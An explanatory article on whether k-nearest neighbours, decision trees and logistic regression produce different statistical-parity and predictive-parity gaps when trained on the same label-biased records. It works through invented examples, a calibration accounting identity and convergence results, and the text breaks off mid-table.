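# Does the choice of classifier change the size of group-fairness gaps when the biased training data are the same?

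## The two fairness gaps and the three classifiers

A classifier is a rule that sorts people or things into categories by their features. Banks use classifiers to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and employers use them to predict which applicants will do a job well. In machine learning, a learning algorithm derives the rule from past records, each of which pairs a person's features (such as test scores, income and years of experience) with a label, the outcome recorded for that person. If the past decisions put one group at a disadvantage, the learned rule tends to do the same to new applicants. Group-fairness researchers measure the disadvantage by comparing statistics across groups, such as the shares of men and women a classifier accepts.

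A firm that wants to screen job applicants might have records of several thousand past applicants. Each record contains a test score, years of experience and some other features, along with whether a hiring committee judged the person suitable. An analyst sets some records aside for testing and uses the rest to train a k-nearest neighbours classifier, a decision tree and a logistic regression. All three use the same records, features and split between training and testing. They differ only in classifier family, which means the type of learning method, whatever its settings. If the committee was harder on one group than on the other, do the three classifiers produce fairness gaps of the same size?

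If a fairness gap comes only from the training data, changing the classifier cannot help, and a firm should spend its money on better records, corrected labels or an explicit fairness constraint. If part of the gap depends on the classifier family, the firm can reduce it with little extra work, since analysts commonly try several families anyway and keep the most accurate. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020), which used the Adult data set of personal incomes, concluded that biased training data may lead to unfair decisions, "but not always". It recommended choosing a model partly by how it passes on bias, and warned that logistic regression does not protect anyone from discrimination, even though people can read its weights.

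### Two gaps from one table of counts

Suppose one of the firm's classifiers has classified 300 test applicants (the numbers are invented). Group A is advantaged and group B is disadvantaged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Selected by the classifier | 100 | 30 |
| Selected, and labelled suitable | 80 | 21 |
| Rejected by the classifier | 100 | 70 |
| Rejected, but labelled suitable | 40 | 24 |

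Write Ŷ = 1 for the favourable prediction (here, selection) and Y = 1 for the favourable label (here, suitable). The statistical-parity gap compares selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

In the table this is 100/200 − 30/100 = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The predictive-parity gap compares precision, which is the share of the selected people whose outcome is in fact favourable:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group A) − P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, group B)

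That gives 80/100 − 21/30 = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

Both formulas subtract the disadvantaged group's figure from the advantaged group's. A positive statistical-parity gap therefore means that the classifier selects a larger share of the advantaged group. A positive predictive-parity gap means that favourable predictions are correct less often for the disadvantaged group. A negative predictive-parity gap means that they are correct more often for that group, which may be a sign that its members had to meet a higher standard to be selected.

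The gaps can move in opposite directions. Suppose a second classifier, trained on the same records, treats group A exactly as before but selects 45 members of group B, of whom 27 carry the label "suitable". The statistical-parity gap falls from 0.20 to 0.05, but precision in group B falls to 27/45 = 0.60, so the predictive-parity gap doubles to 0.20. Someone who reported only the statistical-parity gap would call the second classifier a clear improvement. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives a more harmful example, in which a company selects from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The statistical-parity gap is then zero, but the carelessly chosen group acquires a poor track record because of how the company selected its members.

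Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, trained an off-the-shelf logistic regression on the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 real loan applicants with good or bad credit scores. They compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women because the data contain no single women. The classifier predicted a good score for 0.81 of the men and 0.75 of the women, a statistical-parity gap of 0.06. Its precision was 0.73 for the men and 0.74 for the women, a predictive-parity gap of −0.01. Verma and Rubin judged that the classifier failed the test for statistical parity and passed the one for predictive parity. The cut-off between passing and failing is a matter of judgement.

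Definitions of these gaps vary. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, divide one group's rate by the other's instead of subtracting, which would turn the table's 0.30 and 0.50 into a ratio of 0.60. Some writers link a ratio of at least 0.80 to the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral policy that harms one group more than another. For predictive parity, Barr and colleagues require the groups to match on the reliability of rejections as well as selections. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, require the same but note that other authors mean precision alone, which is the sense used in the formula above. The two gaps are not independent, because a group's base rate (the share of its members with a favourable label) equals its selection rate times its precision,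 plus its rejection rate times the share of rejected people who were suitable.

### Recorded labels, true labels and biased data

Precision depends on whether it is measured against the recorded label, in this case the committee's verdict, or the true label, which unbiased recording would have shown. In the table, the recorded base rate is 120/200 = 0.60 for group A and 45/100 = 0.45 for group B. Suppose that 60 of the 100 members of group B were really suitable, but the committee recorded 15 of them as unsuitable, and that 5 of those 15 are among the 30 whom the classifier selected. Measured on true labels, precision in group B is then 26/30, or about 0.87, and the predictive-parity gap changes from +0.10 to −0.07 even though the predictions are the same. The statistical-parity gap stays at 0.20 because its formula does not use labels.

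Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) warn in *Bias in Machine Learning* that most fairness measures rely on the labels in the data being correct, so a model can satisfy them perfectly and still be exactly as biased as the people who produced the labels. Because real records rarely come with true labels, researchers often start from data they treat as sound and add a bias of known size.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) work with three kinds of data bias. Label bias means that recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a worse direction, for one group. They measure it as the proportion of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels that they flip to unfavourable. In the example, the committee flipped 15 of 60 such labels, or a quarter.

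Under-representation means too few records of a group, or of its favourable outcomes, compared with the population. Ceccon and colleagues delete members of the disadvantaged group regardless of label. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, delete only those with a favourable label, as might happen if good candidates from group B took other offers and never entered the records. If group B again has 100 members, 60 of them suitable, flipping the labels of a quarter of the suitable ones leaves a recorded base rate of 45/100 = 0.45. Deleting a quarter of the suitable ones leaves 45/85, about 0.53. Deleting a quarter of everyone at random leaves 45/75 = 0.60, so the group is smaller in the data but its base rate is unchanged.

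Proxies are features that carry information about group membership. A postcode can act as a proxy for race, and a first name on a CV for gender. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by how well a second classifier, trained on the other features, can predict the group. Proxies that are very weak individually may still be strong in combination. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where a single website visit reveals almost nothing about a person's gender but a long list of visits reveals it. A proxy is harmless by itself, but it lets a classifier apply a biased pattern to one group even after the group attribute has been removed.

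Differences in base rates can be real rather than recording errors. Unequal schooling, for example, can produce a difference in test results that accurate records will show. Hellström and colleagues classify such cases as historical bias, in which accurate measurements reflect a problem in the world.

### How each classifier reaches a decision

An applicant to the firm might have a test score of 60 and four years of experience. Each of the three classifiers estimates the probability that this applicant is suitable and compares it with a decision threshold, usually 0.5. If the estimate is above the threshold, the prediction is favourable.

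**k-nearest neighbours** has almost no training stage beyond storing the records. When the applicant arrives, it computes the distance to every stored record, which is the square root of the summed squared differences across the features. The analyst normally puts the features on a common scale first, so that test points do not outweigh years. The method then finds the k closest records and uses the share labelled "suitable" as its estimate. If k is 5 and two of the five neighbours are labelled "suitable", the estimate is 2/5 = 0.40 and the firm rejects the applicant. With k at 15, nine of the neighbours might be suitable, which would give an estimate of 0.60 and the opposite decision. Mitchell, in *Instance-Based Learning*, illustrates such a reversal between k = 1 and k = 5. The main setting is k, and according to the manual of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, a larger k suppresses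 noise but blurs the boundaries between the classes. The method's inductive bias, meaning the assumption that guides it beyond the records themselves, is that people with similar features tend to share a label.

A nearest-neighbour classifier measures distance using every feature, relevant or not. In Mitchell's example, only two of the 20 features matter. Two people who match on both may still be far apart on the other 18, and the classifier then counts the votes of the wrong neighbours.

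**A decision tree** classifies a record through a series of yes-or-no questions. To build one, the learning method tries cuts on every feature and keeps the one that best separates suitable from unsuitable records. A common measure is Gini impurity, which for two classes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of suitable records. A group of 50 suitable and 50 unsuitable records scores 0.50. If a cut at a test score of 55 puts 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable records on the upper side, and 10 suitable and 40 unsuitable on the lower side, each side scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, a good improvement. The method then repeats the search within each side, one cut at a time and without considering later cuts, until a stopping rule ends it. The final groups are called leaves. The applicant with a score of 60 goes to the upper side, where the next question might be whether experience is at least five years.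 This applicant has less, and lands in a leaf of 12 records, 5 of them suitable. The estimated probability of being suitable is 5/12, or about 0.42, so the tree classifies the applicant as unsuitable.

The main setting for a decision tree is its size, which analysts control by limiting the depth or requiring a minimum number of records in each leaf. Without a limit, the method keeps splitting until the leaves are pure, if the features allow it, and memorises the committee's individual decisions, including the mistakes. Its inductive bias is the assumption that a short list of yes-or-no questions about single features is enough to sort people, and that everyone with the same answers should get the same prediction. A feature that never gives the best split is left out of the tree, whereas in k-nearest neighbours it still counts towards the distance.

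**Logistic regression** multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With a constant of −4 and weights of 0.05 per test point and 0.3 per year of experience, the applicant gets z = −4 + 3 + 1.2 = 0.2, so p is about 0.55 and the firm accepts. Ten fewer test points would give z = −0.3 and p of about 0.43. Training finds the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. The main setting is a penalty on large weights, often a multiple of the sum of their squares. It pulls the weights towards zero, especially those with little support in the data. The inductive bias is that a given increase in one feature changes the log-odds, z, by the same amount for everybody, whatever their other features or group.

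Verma and Rubin published the weights on personal status from their credit model: 0.16 for single men, −0.04 for married men, −0.08 for married or divorced women and −0.14 for divorced men. A married man and an otherwise identical married woman differ by 0.04 in z, which changes the probability by at most one percentage point. Most of the six-point gap in selection therefore probably came from other features, even though the model included gender.

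Regularisation means keeping a model simple, and the three families do this through the value of k, the size of the tree and the penalty. Two decision trees may therefore treat a small group very differently if one has three leaves and the other has three hundred.

### Two meanings of bias

The three methods above gave the applicant the answers no, no and yes, and a larger k would give a fourth. All of these are legitimate readings of the same records. Hellström and colleagues point out that infinitely many functions fit any set of data perfectly and most of them are useless for new cases, so a learning method needs some ground for preferring one to another. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell named that ground "bias" in 1980, and Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. This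 is inductive bias. It can be a restriction, as in plain logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary through its features. It can also be a preference. A tree could in principle grow very large, but tree methods typically favour shorter trees, according to jsstevenson's *Preference and restriction bias in decision trees*, a blog post that follows Mitchell's later textbook.

Most people use "bias" to mean social bias, the unjustified disadvantage of a group. Inductive bias is an assumption that a method uses to learn, such as the assumption that similar people get similar outcomes. It does not imply social bias, and the assumption in this example makes no reference to race or gender. No method could learn without some assumption of this kind, a point that the no-free-lunch theorems make formal. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) summarises the theorems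 as showing that no single algorithm can do well on all problems without strong assumptions. It adds that their practical importance depends on how well a learner's inductive bias matches the problems people have.

The two meanings of bias are connected, though. When the records contain a social bias, the inductive bias of a classifier family affects which parts of the pattern the classifier learns and which it smooths over. Hellström and colleagues describe fairness constraints as additional inductive bias, because a constraint removes the unfair rules from those the method can choose.

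### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A difference between two classifiers can be attributed to the classifier family only if nothing else differed, so both must use the same training records and the same test records. Any bias a researcher plants belongs only in the training data, because a classifier would score higher on a biased test set for reproducing the error. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) takes this approach, as do Ceccon and colleagues. With real records there is usually no clean test set, so precision is measured against the recorded labels.

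The classifiers must also be trained on the same features, prepared in the same way. This includes the group attribute, which analysts often delete. *Classification* explains why deleting it achieves little when there are many features: a classifier that would have used the attribute will find much the same information spread over the others. How readily that happens may well differ between a tree and a nearest-neighbour vote. Comparing a tree that has the attribute with a logistic regression that lacks it therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier family.

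The decision threshold causes the most trouble. A threshold of 0.5 minimises the number of errors if the probabilities are right and both kinds of error are equally bad; an employer who considers a bad hire worse than a missed good one should set it higher. But two classifier families can both use 0.5 and still select very different numbers of people. In the invented example, the first classifier selected 130 of the 300 applicants and the second selected 145. Part of any change in the gaps may come from this difference in the number selected. A classifier that rejects everybody has a statistical-parity gap of zero, but its precision is undefined. Thresholds can also disadvantage small groups in particular. Hellström and colleagues point out that fewer records normally mean less certain predictions, so requiring high certainty may exclude a group simply because there is little data on it.

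A researcher can deal with this in two ways. One is to keep the cut-off at 0.5 for every family, which shows what happens when a user accepts the software's default. The other is to fix the overall selection rate, say by selecting the 130 highest-scoring applicants, which shows whether the families rank people differently. Fixing the rate is awkward for two of the three families. With k at 5, nearest neighbours can produce only six different scores, and a tree produces at most one per leaf, so dozens of applicants may tie at the cut-off. Benger and Ligett, who study scores with a limited number of values, use a rule that selects everyone above the boundary score and draws at random among those on it.

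Chance can also affect the gaps. Only 30 members of group B were selected in the table, so one person changes that group's precision by more than three percentage points. The predictive-parity gap of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily be due to who happened to be in the test set. The statistical-parity gap of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.06 and is less likely to be due to chance. Ceccon and colleagues repeat every training run ten times with different random seeds and report the spread with the average. A comparison of classifier families based on a single split is much less trustworthy.

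## What the data settle before a classifier is chosen

When the firm tests several classifiers on the same applicants, each one may select different people, but the labels and the two groups' base rates stay the same. If the base rates differ, the groups must also differ in at least one of three quantities: the selection rate, precision, or the share of rejected applicants with positive labels. Simple algebra gives the exact relationship between these quantities and the base rates.

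### An identity for calibrated scores

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives the relationship for globally calibrated scores. A score is a predicted probability that a person's label is favourable. Global calibration means that, among people with the same score, the share with a favourable label equals that score. If 100 applicants have a score of 0.7, 70 of them should have a favourable label. Scores can be globally calibrated but miscalibrated within each group. Of those 100 applicants, 60 might belong to group A, with 48 favourable labels (80%), and 40 to group B, with 22 (55%). A score of 0.7 is then too low for group A and too high for group B.

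Write Y for the label (1 if favourable, 0 if not), Z for the score and G for the group (1 for group A, 0 for group B). The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. When one of them is G, it has a simple form:

Cov(Y, G) = p(1 − p) × (average of Y in group A − average of Y in group B)

Here p is the share of people who belong to group A. A group's base rate is its average Y, so Cov(Y, G) is the base-rate gap multiplied by p(1 − p). Likewise, Cov(Z, G) is the gap in average scores multiplied by p(1 − p). The derivation takes three steps.

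1. The law of total covariance splits Cov(Y, G) into two parts: the average covariance of Y and G among people with the same score, and the covariance, across scores, between the average of Y and the average of G at each score.
2. Global calibration means that the average of Y at each score is the score itself, so the part that runs across scores becomes the covariance between Z and the average of G at each score.
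3. Applying the same law to Z and G shows that this is simply Cov(Z, G), because Z does not vary among people with the same score.

The result is:

Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration by group + Cov(Z, G)

Miscalibration by group is the average covariance of label and group among people with the same score. It sums the differences between the groups' shares of favourable labels at each score (0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 for the 100 applicants above), giving more weight to scores with more people and a more even mix of the two groups. The left side contains no predictions, so an analyst can calculate it before training anything.

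### The same identity for yes-or-no decisions

The statistical-parity gap and the predictive-parity gap describe decisions rather than scores, so Elzayn and Goldin turn a classifier's decisions into a score with two values. Every selected person gets the classifier's overall precision, and every rejected person gets its overall false omission rate, the share of rejected people whose label is favourable. This score is globally calibrated by construction, even if the classifier's own probabilities were badly calibrated.

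Putting the two-valued score into the identity gives:

p(1 − p) × base-rate gap = w₁ × predictive-parity gap + w₀ × omission gap + (P − F) × p(1 − p) × statistical-parity gap

This form follows from Elzayn and Goldin's algebra, although their paper goes on to a version with error rates instead. The symbols not yet defined are:

- P, the precision among everyone selected, and F, the false omission rate among everyone rejected, with both groups together;
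- the omission gap, the false omission rate in group A minus that in group B;
- w₁, the share of all people whom the classifier selects, multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is group A's share of the selected;
- w₀, the same calculation for the rejected.

Suppose the test data contain 1,000 people from each group, and 500 in group A and 300 in group B have the label "suitable". Then p is 0.5, the base-rate gap is 0.20, and the left side is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Two hypothetical classifiers each select 750 people.

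| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A (suitable) | 500 (400) | 400 (300) |
| Selected from group B (suitable) | 250 (200) | 350 (190) |
| Statistical-parity gap | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Predictive-parity gap | 0 | 0.21 |
| Omission gap | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| P − F | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Contribution of precision | 0 | 0.019 |
| Contribution of omissions | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Contribution of selection rates | 0.040 | 0.005 |
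| Sum | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The data determine the sum, but how it divides among unequal selection, unequal precision and unequal omissions depends on the classifier. With classifier 1, four fifths of the sum comes from unequal selection. With classifier 2, nine tenths comes from unequal precision and unequal omissions. Classifier 1 is also more accurate. Its predictions match the label for 82.5% of the people, compared with 71.5% for classifier 2.

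A classifier's accuracy affects which fairness gaps reflect the 0.20 difference in base rates. A classifier that makes no mistakes has a precision of 1 and a false omission rate of 0 in both groups. It selects each group at its base rate, so the statistical-parity gap is 0.20. A lottery selects both groups at the same rate, so it has no statistical-parity gap. Its precision and false omission rate in each group both equal that group's base rate, so the gap in each measure is 0.20.

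The statistical-parity gap can exceed the base-rate gap, as it does for Classifier 1 (0.25 against 0.20). If a classifier has the same precision (P) and the same false omission rate (F) in both groups, its statistical-parity gap equals the base-rate gap divided by P − F. With P − F at 0.64, that would be 0.20/0.64, or about 0.31. Among such classifiers, the less accurate ones therefore have larger statistical-parity gaps. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022) calls unfairness "introduced" when the disparity in a model's predictions is larger than the disparity in the training labels, and proposes measuring it by comparing the two.

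The identity also holds for true labels, as long as every term uses them. Suppose the committee wrongly recorded 100 suitable members of group B as unsuitable, and classifier 1 selected 25 of them. The true base-rate gap is then 0.10 and the sum is 0.025. The statistical-parity gap is still 0.25, but precision in group B rises from 0.80 to 0.90, which gives a predictive-parity gap of −0.10. The omission gap becomes −0.03. Selection now contributes 0.038, and the two negative gaps reduce the sum to 0.025.

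Error rates lead to a similar conclusion. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) starts from the fact that a group's selection rate equals the share of the group that is suitable (the base rate) times the share of suitable people selected (the true-positive rate), plus the share of the group that is unsuitable times the share of unsuitable people selected (the false-positive rate). If the true-positive and false-positive rates are each the same across groups, the statistical-parity gap equals the base-rate gap times the difference between those two rates. The gap is then zero only if the base rates are equal or the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate, which means the classifier does no better than chance.

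In an invented example, a third of 6,000 experienced workers repay their mortgages on time, as do a tenth of 2,000 young workers. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 in both groups selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. To select 30% of each group while keeping the true-positive rates at 0.7, the bank needs a false-positive rate of 0.10 for experienced workers and about 0.26 for young ones. The groups differ even more in precision. The counts imply a precision gap (the predictive-parity gap) of 0.33 when the error rates are equal and 0.54 when the selection rates are equal.

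### The test on court records

Elzayn and Goldin's main result splits Cov(Z, G) again, this time by label. It takes a weighted sum of miscalibration by group and what they call imbalance, the difference in average score between members of the two groups who have the same label. This sum, which they call the "unfairness budget", equals the mean squared error of the score multiplied by the amount by which group A's share of the people with favourable labels exceeds its share of those with unfavourable ones. Unlike Cov(Y, G), the budget depends on the classifier, because a less accurate classifier has a larger squared error. For the two invented classifiers it is 0.030 and 0.042.

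Elzayn and Goldin tested this result on COMPAS data, which record whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years. They used logistic regression, decision trees, random forests (which average many trees) and gradient boosting (which adds trees to correct earlier errors). They withheld race from every model and trained each one first on a single feature and then on progressively more, so that accuracy improved. In all four families, the measured total stayed close to the value predicted from the squared error, and it fell as the models became more accurate. The results were the same on the Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing data. The split between miscalibration and imbalance shifted as features were added, and some components changed sign.

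This agreement is weaker evidence than it may look, because the identity is algebraic and holds for any calibrated score. The test could have failed only if the estimates were rough or the scores poorly calibrated. It doesn't show how much two classifier families differ in either gap, and it didn't include nearest neighbours. Elzayn and Goldin also recalibrated every model with isotonic regression, which replaces the original scores with a rising step function fitted to the observed outcomes. A firm that applies a cut-off of 0.5 to a tree's original scores may therefore select different people than it would with the recalibrated scores. The two-valued score avoids this problem because it uses the classifier's decisions unchanged.

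The identity is also limited because it adds signed quantities. If a score is too low for group A in one range and too low for group B in another, the two errors can cancel in the total, although people are misjudged in both ranges. Elzayn and Goldin point out that this arithmetic cancellation does not morally justify the errors. They also found that many existing fairness methods mostly exchange one kind of unfairness for another. When they penalised imbalance in a logistic regression, imbalance fell but miscalibration grew, and the total rose because the model became less accurate.

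### Why the families should agree when data are plentiful

The identity does not determine how the sum is divided, so the classifier families could in principle differ a lot. Statistical learning theory gives a reason to expect these differences to shrink as the number of records grows.

For any set of features, no rule makes fewer mistakes on average than the Bayes classifier, which selects a person if the true probability of a favourable label, given that person's features, is at least 0.5. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because the true probabilities are unknown. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) divides the extra mistakes a trained classifier makes into estimation error and approximation error. Estimation error comes from having a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Approximation error comes from choosing among rules that don't include the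 best one, so more data can't remove it.

In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that the error of k-nearest neighbours approaches the minimum for every possible distribution of the data, provided that k grows with the number of records but becomes an ever smaller fraction of it. Setting k to the square root of the number of records meets both conditions, and gives 100 neighbours for 10,000 records. A fixed k is not enough. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of a population in which everyone has a 0.9 probability of a favourable label. The best rule selects everyone and is wrong 10% of the time. A classifier that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour selects only about 90% of people and is wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), however many records it has.

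The guarantee for decision trees has more conditions. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) proves that the usual method of building a tree one cut at a time approaches the minimum error if the true probability is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, and these effects don't vary too much. This method can fail when features matter only in combination. Suppose that applicants are suitable if they have either a high test score or long experience, but not both, and that the four combinations are equally common. Half of the applicants on either side of any single cut are then suitable, so no first cut improves the Gini impurity, even though two levels of cuts would sort everyone correctly. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) discusses this kind of failure. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning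 Estimators* (2024) proves that trees built one cut at a time do worse than the best tree of any shape on a large class of such patterns.

Logistic regression approaches the best rule only if its form is right, or at least if a straight boundary in the features it uses separates people whose probability of a positive label is above 0.5 from those below. Otherwise, more records bring it closer to a different rule. An analyst can often improve the form by adding features, such as the product of test score and experience.

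Two classifiers that both approach the best rule select nearly the same people, so they have nearly the same gaps. They can still disagree about people whose probability is very close to 0.5, because misjudging those people barely reduces accuracy. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) notes that the best rule is generally not unique for people exactly on the boundary, so even optimal classifiers can have a range of statistical-parity gaps. If a fifth of group B sat at exactly 0.5, one best rule could select all of them and another none, and the two gaps would differ by 0.20 with no difference in accuracy.

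If classifier families still differ with unlimited data, the difference must therefore come from a model with the wrong form, a pattern that trees miss because they choose one cut at a time, a setting that doesn't adapt to the amount of data, or many people on the decision boundary. Other differences should fade as the data grow. The gap that the families converge on could still be large. If the committee's verdicts were biased, training on more of them brings every classifier closer to the best rule for predicting biased verdicts.

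### How quickly the differences fade

A result that holds in the limit of unlimited data would be of little use to a firm with several thousand records if classifiers approached that limit very slowly. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, studied this question by splitting gaps in error rates into differences in noise, bias and variance between the groups. Noise is the error that even the best rule makes. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error of the classifier's typical prediction compared with the best rule, and variance is the error from predictions that change with the training sample. Chen and colleagues describe a difference in bias as typical of linear models with the wrong form, which may fit one group well and the other badly. A difference in variance can arise when one group has fewer records and the model is very flexible.

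Chen and colleagues point out that noise cancels when an analyst compares two models, because it does not depend on the learning method. The cancellation is exact for squared error. When the analyst counts wrong decisions instead, their formula multiplies the noise by a factor that depends on how often the classifier agrees with the best rule, so the cancellation is only approximate unless both models agree with that rule equally often.

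They then trained random forests on the Adult data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap between men and women in false-negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) by 40%. From the fitted curves, they estimated that with unlimited data this gap would still be about 0.04, and the gap in false-positive rates about 0.08. They report similar results for logistic regression and decision trees. This suggests that a comparison based on 1,000 records may partly reflect how well each type of classifier learns from a small sample. These results come from only one data set, and extrapolating a curve to unlimited data is risky.

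Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved a limit on miscalibration that applies to any learning method. If a score's squared error exceeds that of the best score based on both the features and the group by e, the average absolute miscalibration by group is at most 4√e. As e goes to zero, the gap between the groups' average scores must also approach the base-rate gap. In the identity, accurate scores therefore shift the sum from miscalibration to Cov(Z, G). The bound is loose, however, since an excess error of only 0.0025 still allows an average miscalibration of 0.20, and up to 0.32 for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The paper also shows that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case.

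Their experiments on the Adult data used only logistic regression. The score became more equally reliable across groups with more training records, and less so when they removed features or increased the penalty on the weights. Among people with the same outcome, scores still differed between groups, regardless of the number of records.

Liu and colleagues' result applies to scores and does not guarantee equal precision after the 0.5 cut-off. If a perfectly calibrated score averages 0.9 among the selected members of group A and 0.6 among those of group B, the groups' precision will also be 0.9 and 0.6. Several classifier families may therefore converge on the same large predictive-parity gap.

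### When features are less informative about one group

Even the best possible rule can favour one group when the base rates are equal, all the labels are correct and both groups are the same size. This happens when the features are less informative about one group than the other.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people in each group are suitable, and that a test has only two results, high and low. In group A, 300 people score high, of whom 240 are suitable. In group B, only 100 people score high, of whom 60 are suitable, and the other 240 suitable people are among the 900 low scorers. In both groups, most high scorers are suitable and most low scorers are not, so the best rule is to select the high scorers, whether or not the classifier knows the group. This rule selects 30% of group A and 10% of group B, a statistical-parity gap of 0.20. Precision is 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B, so the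 predictive-parity gap is also 0.20. The left side of the identity is zero, and the omission gap of about −0.18 balances the two positive gaps.

*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) reviews a similar case from economics, a 1972 model by Edmund Phelps in which two groups are equally productive but employers receive signals of different quality about them. If each worker's wage equals their expected productivity, both groups earn the same on average, so Aigner and Cain argued in 1977 that the model did not describe economic discrimination. In the example above, the average estimated probability is likewise 0.30 in both groups if the estimates account for group membership. The selection gap appears only because the firm turns the estimates into yes-or-no decisions.

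Haider, Clifton and Zhou (2022), in *Unfair AI*, used simulated college applicants to examine the problem. The test score predicted success only for the privileged group, and the school grade average, a noisier predictor, only for the unprivileged group. Both groups had equal base rates and correct labels, and group membership was not among the models' inputs. The three models were naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class; a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes; and a decision tree with at most five levels. The table gives the models' selection rates and the predictive-parity gaps that follow from the paper's figures.

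| Base rate | Classifier | Selected, privileged | Selected, unprivileged | Statistical-parity gap | Predictive-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Naive Bayes | 21.1% | 15.4% | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | Support vector machine | 21.7% | 19.4% | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | Decision tree | 21.7% | 21.7% | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | Naive Bayes | 49.9% | 49.4% | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | Support vector machine | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.00 | 0.15 |
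| 0.50 | Decision tree | 52.5% | 57.9% | −0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | Naive Bayes | 78.3% | 85.6% | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | Support vector machine | 77.3% | 81.3% | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | Decision tree | 77.6% | 82.7% | −0.05 | 0.10 |

For naive Bayes, the direction of the statistical-parity gap depends on the base rate. When few applicants are suitable, the classifier rejects uncertain cases, so the unprivileged group, whose features are less informative, gets fewer places. When most are suitable, it selects uncertain cases, so the unprivileged group gets more places, but many go to people who will not succeed. In this case, naive Bayes selected 61% of the unsuitable members of the unprivileged group, compared with 14% in the privileged group. The predictive-parity gap was positive in all nine cases. When Haider and colleagues made the grade average as reliable as the test score, the selection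 gaps almost disappeared.

The gap also depended on the classifier when the records were the same. At a base rate of 0.25, the statistical-parity gap was 0.06 with naive Bayes and zero with the decision tree. Haider and colleagues call naive Bayes optimal for bell-shaped features, but it was not the best possible rule here, because it assumes that each feature follows one bell curve within a class, and mixing the two groups produces two overlapping curves. Haider and colleagues also generated only one data set of 10,000 records for each base rate, so differences of a percentage point may be due to chance.

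Real records show signs of the same problem. Haider and colleagues report that in the COMPAS data, the number of juvenile felonies alone correctly predicted reoffending for 61% of the white defendants and 50% of the Black defendants. Chen and colleagues found that among managers and executives in the Adult data, their model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded features may explain more of the variation in men's pay than in women's in those jobs. If so, a different classifier can distribute the errors differently, but it cannot recover information that the records don't contain. Both teams recommend looking for features that predict better for the group on which the model does worse.

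## How each classifier turns biased records into decisions

Classifier families that would make the same decisions if trained on unlimited records can make very different ones when trained on a few thousand. Suppose 60% of each group is suitable, and the committee recorded everyone correctly except half of the suitable members of group B, whom it recorded as unsuitable. The recorded base rate is then 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B.

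Suppose also that the features reveal nothing useful except a person's group. Postcode identifies the group, while test scores and years of experience vary from person to person but are unrelated to suitability. An applicant's nearest neighbours then all come from the applicant's own group, and each is labelled "suitable" with probability 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B.

### The same records, four results

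With k = 1, the classifier copies the label of the nearest record. It selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the statistical-parity gap equals the gap in recorded base rates.

With k = 5, it selects an applicant if at least three of the five neighbours carry the label "suitable". If q is the recorded base rate and C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j neighbours out of five, the expected share selected is:

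Σ C(5, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(5 − j), for j = 3, 4, 5

For group A this gives 0.3456 + 0.2592 + 0.0778, or about 0.68. For group B it gives 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024, or about 0.16. With k = 15, the sum runs from 8 to 15 and gives 0.79 for group A and 0.05 for group B.

An unpenalised logistic regression estimates a probability of 0.60 for everyone in group A and 0.30 for everyone in group B. At a threshold of 0.5, it selects all of group A and nobody from group B.

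| Classifier | Selected, group A | Selected, group B | Statistical-parity gap | Accuracy on recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 55% |
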